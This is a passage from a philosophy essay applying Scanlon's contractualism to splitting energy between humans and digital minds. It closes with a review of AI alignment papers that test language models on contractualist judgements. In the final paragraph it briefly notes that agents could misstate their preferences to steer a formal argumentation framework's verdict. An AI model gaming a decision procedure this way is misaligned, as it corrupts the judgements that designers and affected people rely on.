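Limits on copying reduce the number of claims people have to weigh, but they do not guarantee a division that no one could reasonably reject. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel raised this problem in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). He argued that the very poor can reasonably reject an arrangement that leaves them in desperate need when others could relieve it. The very rich can reasonably reject one that takes away most of what their lives depend on, because everyone has reason to care about their own life as well as about people in general. If the gap between them is wide enough, the most the rich have to give up may be less than the least the poor have to settle for. There may then be no principle that neither side could reasonably reject.

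The same thing could happen between a human and a super-beneficiary. Suppose the digital mind in the hundred-unit case already has 99 units of energy and the human has 1. The human needs 30 for a decent life and can reasonably reject anything less. The mind has built its life around its share and can reasonably refuse to lose more than a tenth of its welfare. To avoid that loss it must keep about 80 units, so it can reject any division that gives the human more than about 20. At least one of them can therefore reasonably reject any division proposed.

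This deadlock depends on scarcity and on who already holds the energy. If the supply grew to about 152 units and the mind still held 99 per cent of it, the mind could give the human 30 units and lose only a tenth of its welfare. If nobody held the energy yet, the mind would need another argument for keeping 80 units. Nagel's argument is also weaker if the human has 99 units and the mind has 1. The mind's welfare is then 100, about the same as the human's, so the mind is not in the position of Nagel's poor unless it will stop running without more energy.

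What follows from a deadlock depends on how the test is worded. For Parfit, an act is wrong if and only if it is disallowed by some principle that no one could reasonably reject. If there are no such principles, nothing the parties do with the energy is wrong. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon writes instead that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. On that wording, every division is wrong, and so is leaving the energy unused. He also raises the darker possibility that the hope of justifying morality to everyone is "unfulfillable".

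### Letting the weaker objection give way

In this example, each party's limit is fixed without considering the other's objection. One way to resolve this is to compare the objections and adopt the norm that attracts the weakest complaints, as Suikkanen explained in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (2005). This method should always produce an answer unless several norms tie.

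However, the answer depends on what people measure the complaints against. They could compare two divisions at a time, as in the Complaint Model. Or they could measure every complaint against what that party would have with all 100 units, and choose the division whose largest complaint is smallest. The second method never gives the human less, and it gives more in two of these three cases:

| Moral value of welfare | Human's units, comparing divisions in pairs | Human's units, measuring from having everything |
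|---|---|---|
| Welfare itself | 0.99 | 12.5 |
| Square root of welfare | 17.7 | 29.4 |
| Logarithm of welfare | 50 | 50 |

Having everything is an odd baseline, since hardly anyone can complain about not getting it. But with three or more parties, pairwise comparisons between divisions can form a cycle, and every division may then lose to some other one, which is another kind of deadlock.

Someone who agrees with Nagel could also reply that comparing objections misses his point, because a person may have sufficient reason to refuse a sacrifice even if someone else has a stronger reason to want it. Scanlon's recent work leaves some room for this. In discussing cases like Grey's, he imagines someone choosing a rule about organs for herself alone. She might have sufficient reason to choose either secure possession of her own organs or the right to claim other people's. If so, it seems possible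 for two parties to have sufficient reason to insist on opposite rules.

Scanlon does not draw that conclusion. He uses the example to show that rejecting a principle for everyone requires more than choosing for oneself, because it denies other people an option they may have sufficient reason to prefer. This makes it harder for either party to reject a principle, so deadlocks should be less common, though they may still be possible.

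### Lotteries and equal shares as a fallback

If comparing objections doesn't settle the matter, the parties might toss a coin, but this works badly for anything they can divide. If the human and the mind toss a coin for all 100 units, the human's welfare will be either 100 or zero, which averages 50, and the mind's will average 500. Equal shares would guarantee them about 71 and 707. The coin toss therefore gives both of them lower expected welfare, and it leaves the loser with nothing.

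A coin toss makes more sense when two equal claimants want something they cannot share, such as the only computer that could run either of two minds, than when one group of claimants is larger than the other. Scanlon now thinks contractualists found coin tosses between unequal groups plausible because they compared only one reason on each side.

Equal shares would not satisfy the mind in the deadlock either. Its welfare would fall from 995 to 707, a loss of 29 per cent, when it can reasonably refuse to lose more than 10 per cent. Calling equal shares a fallback does not answer that objection, because a fallback is also a principle that someone can reject. Arguing that both parties should accept it because having no rule would be worse repeats Gaus's comparison, which makes the division depend on bargaining power again. A human who could keep 64 units by fighting could refuse an equal share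 of 50.

The case for equal shares is better before anyone holds the energy. Nobody has to measure how efficiently a mind turns energy into welfare, and designers cannot increase a mind's share by making it more efficient. A human who thinks the mind would make better use of the energy can still give some away. These reasons favor equal shares but don't make them neutral. Someone who wanted equal welfare would give the human about 99 units and the mind about 1.

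### Questions that may have no answer

A deadlock has a definite result, because every division fails. This differs from a possibility Scanlon concedes, that some moral questions may have no determinate answer. On his view, moral facts are facts about whether people's reasons for rejecting principles are sufficient, and some claims about reasons may be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

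Scanlon illustrates the difficulty with promises. People should sometimes break a promise to help someone in serious need. But if promises stopped binding whenever breaking them would do someone else more good, nobody could rely on them. So the right rule allows breaking a promise only when the need is serious enough, but Scanlon does not think anyone can say in general how serious that is. A rule for dividing energy might have the same gap, for example if it protected everyone's share unless someone else was in serious need.

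In the hundred-unit case, if nobody holds the energy yet, the human can clearly reject a share of 1 unit and probably cannot reject a share of 50. There may be no fact about whether the human could reject 25. A total utilitarian needs a numerical scale for comparing everyone's welfare, while Scanlon needs only yes-or-no answers about whether a reason is sufficient against the opposing ones, though some of those questions may have no answer.

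A convention can sometimes settle which division to follow. Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices applies when people need some practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want. If they widely accept one that is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome, it is wrong not to follow it. One of his examples is privacy, which societies can protect in different ways. Once people have adopted reasonable rules for protecting it, it is wrong to break them.

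If people need a rule and have not adopted one, they have to help get one accepted. Scanlon thinks privately following one's own preferred scheme is not enough. A human who quietly used only 40 units while everyone else took what they could would have done too little. Working to get a rule accepted could help people choose between shares of 20 and 25 units if both were acceptable. It would not resolve Nagel's deadlock, because somebody could still reasonably reject any practice they adopted.

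### Whether "reasonable" assumes the answer

Even when the test gives a clear answer, that may be only because people already had the answer in mind when they decided what was reasonable. The philosopher Judith Thomson raised this objection in 1990. Torturing babies for fun is plainly cruel and wrong, which is why people have such strong reason to reject any principle that allows it. It would then be circular to say that it is wrong because they can reject such a principle. Suikkanen counted seventeen philosophers who had made similar objections since Scanlon's 1998 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as a dilemma, because people can't use the test unless they already know which acts are wrong, and if they know that, they don't need the test.

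The encyclopedia replies that people can't reject a principle on the grounds that "it is wrong" or "it is unfair", because they reach those conclusions by comparing objections. A human offered 1 unit has to explain what it would be like to live on it. Suikkanen gives a similar account of cruelty, in which the physical or psychological damage gives the victim a reason to object, and the test then explains why the act deserves the condemnation that "cruel" expresses.

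It is harder to explain how people can weigh such objections without relying on moral beliefs they already hold. Suikkanen answers that they should rely on judgements about what they have reason to avoid in their own lives. Others can challenge these judgements by checking the facts and checking for consistency. For example, people may reject a duty to help others because they expect it to take over their lives, but taxes and fire brigades can provide much of that help. And if a human says that the mind's loss matters less because the mind would still be very well off, the human must accept the same argument when an animal's trustee makes it about the human's loss. These checks rule out some careless judgements, but people whose judgements pass both could still disagree about whether to use the square root or the logarithm.

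Critics also argue that contractualism gives people an unnecessary motive. They say the reason not to punch someone is that it hurts, and nobody needs principles to see that. Suikkanen replies that drunk driving is wrong even when nobody is hurt, as with Abraham and Bill, so the reason against it can't be an injury. Taking a little extra from a shared energy reserve may be similar, since one person's extra unit might make no noticeable difference to anyone else.

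Scanlon replies that "reasonable" is not itself a moral word, because it refers only to having sufficient reason within a specified range. Calling someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the evidence clearly supports, for example, is not a moral criticism. The moral content of his test comes from the reasons it includes and the importance it gives them. He accepts that considering everyone's reasons and giving similar reasons equal importance are plausibly moral conditions. He defends them by arguing that this is an appealing way to live with others, rather than by claiming that people have a right to such treatment, which would itself need explaining.

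He is less confident about deciding which reasons are relevant. He admits that whether a stranger's brief enjoyment should count against someone else's great pain is "broadly speaking a moral question". He thinks this weakens his theory's explanatory power, though he still considers the theory the best way to understand such cases. This matters in the hundred-unit case, where people have to decide whether a very happy mind's wish for 288 more units of welfare counts at all against a human's need for a decent life. If that is a moral question too, the test does not settle it from non-moral starting points.

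Darwall asks why a utilitarian could not say that it is unreasonable to reject whatever produces the most welfare. His answer is that Scanlon must be assuming that everyone has equal standing to demand a justification from everyone else. Something may be desirable because it would increase a mind's welfare, but that does not by itself give the mind a claim on anyone. A utilitarian needs a further argument to show that the mind has such a claim.

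Darwall supports this reading with Scanlon's example of a rich landowner who controls a negotiation over water and dislikes anyone questioning his position. It would be reasonable for the others to propose that everyone is entitled to a minimum supply, but it might not be rational, because this could anger him and leave them with less. The digital mind that could keep only 4 units in a fight is in much the same position when it asks for 50. Its equal standing entitles it to ask for 50 but does not show that 50 is the right share.

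Another worry is that cultures may differ about what is reasonable. In *The Role of Political Argument in Justice as Impartiality*, Dowding defends Barry against the charge that reasonableness therefore cannot support a universal theory of justice. He argues that Barry's theory has a universal structure but is compatible with weak relativism, because it leads to liberal principles under present conditions but would permit arrangements we would now consider illiberal at some other times and places.

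A universal structure would allow later generations to divide resources differently without anyone having made a mistake. It helps less when people with different ideas of what is reasonable have to share the same resources at the same time. Suppose humans regard the deletion of an individual as a terrible loss, while a community of digital minds that regularly merge regards it as minor. The structure requires both groups to consider each other's reasons, but they also need some agreement about how serious the loss is.

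### Parfit's bridge to rule consequentialism

Contractualism also has to remain different from its rivals. Parfit would lift two of its restrictions and let people appeal to impersonal reasons, such as the overall value of outcomes, and speak on behalf of a group. Scanlon could answer that impersonal reasons are irrelevant by definition, because his test covers only what people owe to one another. Parfit replies that this works only if "wrong" just means "fails the test". If Scanlon also claims that failing the test makes an act blameworthy, or gives others reason for indignation, he cannot exclude impersonal reasons by definition.

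In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that the best versions of contractualism, Kant's ethics and rule consequentialism support the same principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he began with the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. He argued that these are the only principles everyone could rationally choose as universal laws, and that every alternative would face a stronger objection than anyone could raise against them. They would therefore also be the principles no one could reasonably reject.

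There seem to be obvious exceptions, where the best rules would impose a great burden on one person to give small benefits to many others. In some of these cases, such as Jones in the transmitter room, rule consequentialists may agree that the best rule is to help the one person. In the others, Parfit needs his revisions. The burdened person still has the same objection, but the revisions allow everyone else to object that her preferred principle would make the outcome worse overall.

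In the hundred-unit case, the human objects to 1–99 because it leaves them with a welfare of 10. Under Parfit's version, anyone could answer that equal shares produce a total of 778 when 1,005 is possible. But the outcome with the greatest total may not be the best, because Parfit gives priority to people who are worse off. He also denies that allowing impersonal reasons would make contractualism a form of consequentialism. He says that in most cases people could appeal directly to what would happen to them, without needing to mention the value of the outcome.

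The difference would be greatest in decisions about whom to create. An uncreated digital mind still could not object, but under Parfit's version existing people could reject a ban on creating it, because the ban would forgo about 905 units of welfare. If they can object to leaving future people a poorer world, then by the same reasoning they can object to leaving out a super-beneficiary. They might also have reasons against creating it, but they could no longer defend the ban by saying that nobody could object.

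Scanlon accepts that his revised view, which lets numbers count, is closer to utilitarianism than his old one. But it still requires any reason for rejecting a principle to belong to a single individual.

This requirement may rarely change the result in practice. Once enough one-year claims balance a human's claim to 50 years, one more mind with a one-year claim can reject the human's preferred principle on its own behalf. Adding up the claims would lead to the same decision. The revised view differs more from utilitarianism when Scanlon excludes some claims as irrelevant, since a utilitarian has no obvious reason to exclude any gain in happiness.

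Scanlon's deeper reply is that contractualists would still justify principles to each person, even where they reached the same conclusions as utilitarians. The encyclopedia adds that people drawn to contractualism as an alternative to consequentialism will probably think Parfit's version abandons contractualism's main commitments. If they refuse his revisions, their view remains a third option. But they have to accept some results that Parfit finds clearly false, such as treating Jack instead of a million others, unless they let the number of people affected count, as Scanlon now does.

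### Attempts to compute the test

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational people would reach with full information and unlimited time. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of computation, so a system would choose between methods that need less. It might follow an existing rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation, which they call virtual bargaining, when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

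They tested this by instructing four language models to follow rules, simulate a bargain, choose between these methods, or give a simple judgement with no further guidance. The main test had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open the protected file of a colleague it could not contact. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, while in the 120 easy ones it would bring a small benefit only to the rule-breaker.

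Models that followed rules did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated bargaining were almost always right but produced the most text, which Levine and colleagues used to measure effort. Letting a model choose its method gave results in between, and helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model. Answers counted as right if they matched those the researchers had written using mutual benefit as the standard. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply this standard when told to, but not that no one could reasonably reject the resulting answers.

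Despite its name, the proposal is closer to contractarianism than to Scanlon's view. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring mutual benefit by the Nash product. In the hundred-unit case, if the alternative is a fight, this measure again gives the human 82 units and the mind 18, or the reverse if the mind is stronger.

Levine and colleagues require the agreement to be free from coercion, but this does not remove the problem. Suppose the human peacefully owns 64 units, the mind owns 4, and they can obtain another 32 only by working together. Even with no threats, the formula gives the human 82 and the mind 18. Levine and colleagues say that one could instead aim for the solution that no one could reasonably reject, and that much of their framework would still work, but they did not test that version.

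*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) stays closer to Scanlon. It uses a formal system called ASPIC+, which builds arguments from facts and rules and works out which arguments defeat which. Each argument for or against an action has to rest on one individual's reason, stated in terms of a value that anyone in a similar position could appeal to. Every reason has a weight, and the strongest one decides the outcome, however many people are on the other side. Scanlon has since given up this one-against-one comparison.

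The paper illustrates the framework with a household assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell that person's partner. The smoker's interest in privacy has a weight of 3, and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, which is just enough to count. The smoker's reason is stronger, so the assistant keeps the secret. If both weights were 3, each argument would defeat the other and the framework would give no verdict. The paper contains no other worked examples and no experiments.

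Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also describe their method as virtual bargaining, but they leave out what each party would have if talks failed, so a stronger party gains nothing from being able to win a fight. Power could still affect the result through the weights given to arguments. They acknowledge that agents could manipulate their stated preferences to control which arguments win, and that the link between an argument's weight and reasonable rejection remains informal. In the hundred-unit case, a mind could win just by giving its wish for energy a higher weight than the human's. If designers set the weights instead, as the researchers expect they usually would, the result would depend on how much importance the designers gave each party's reasons.
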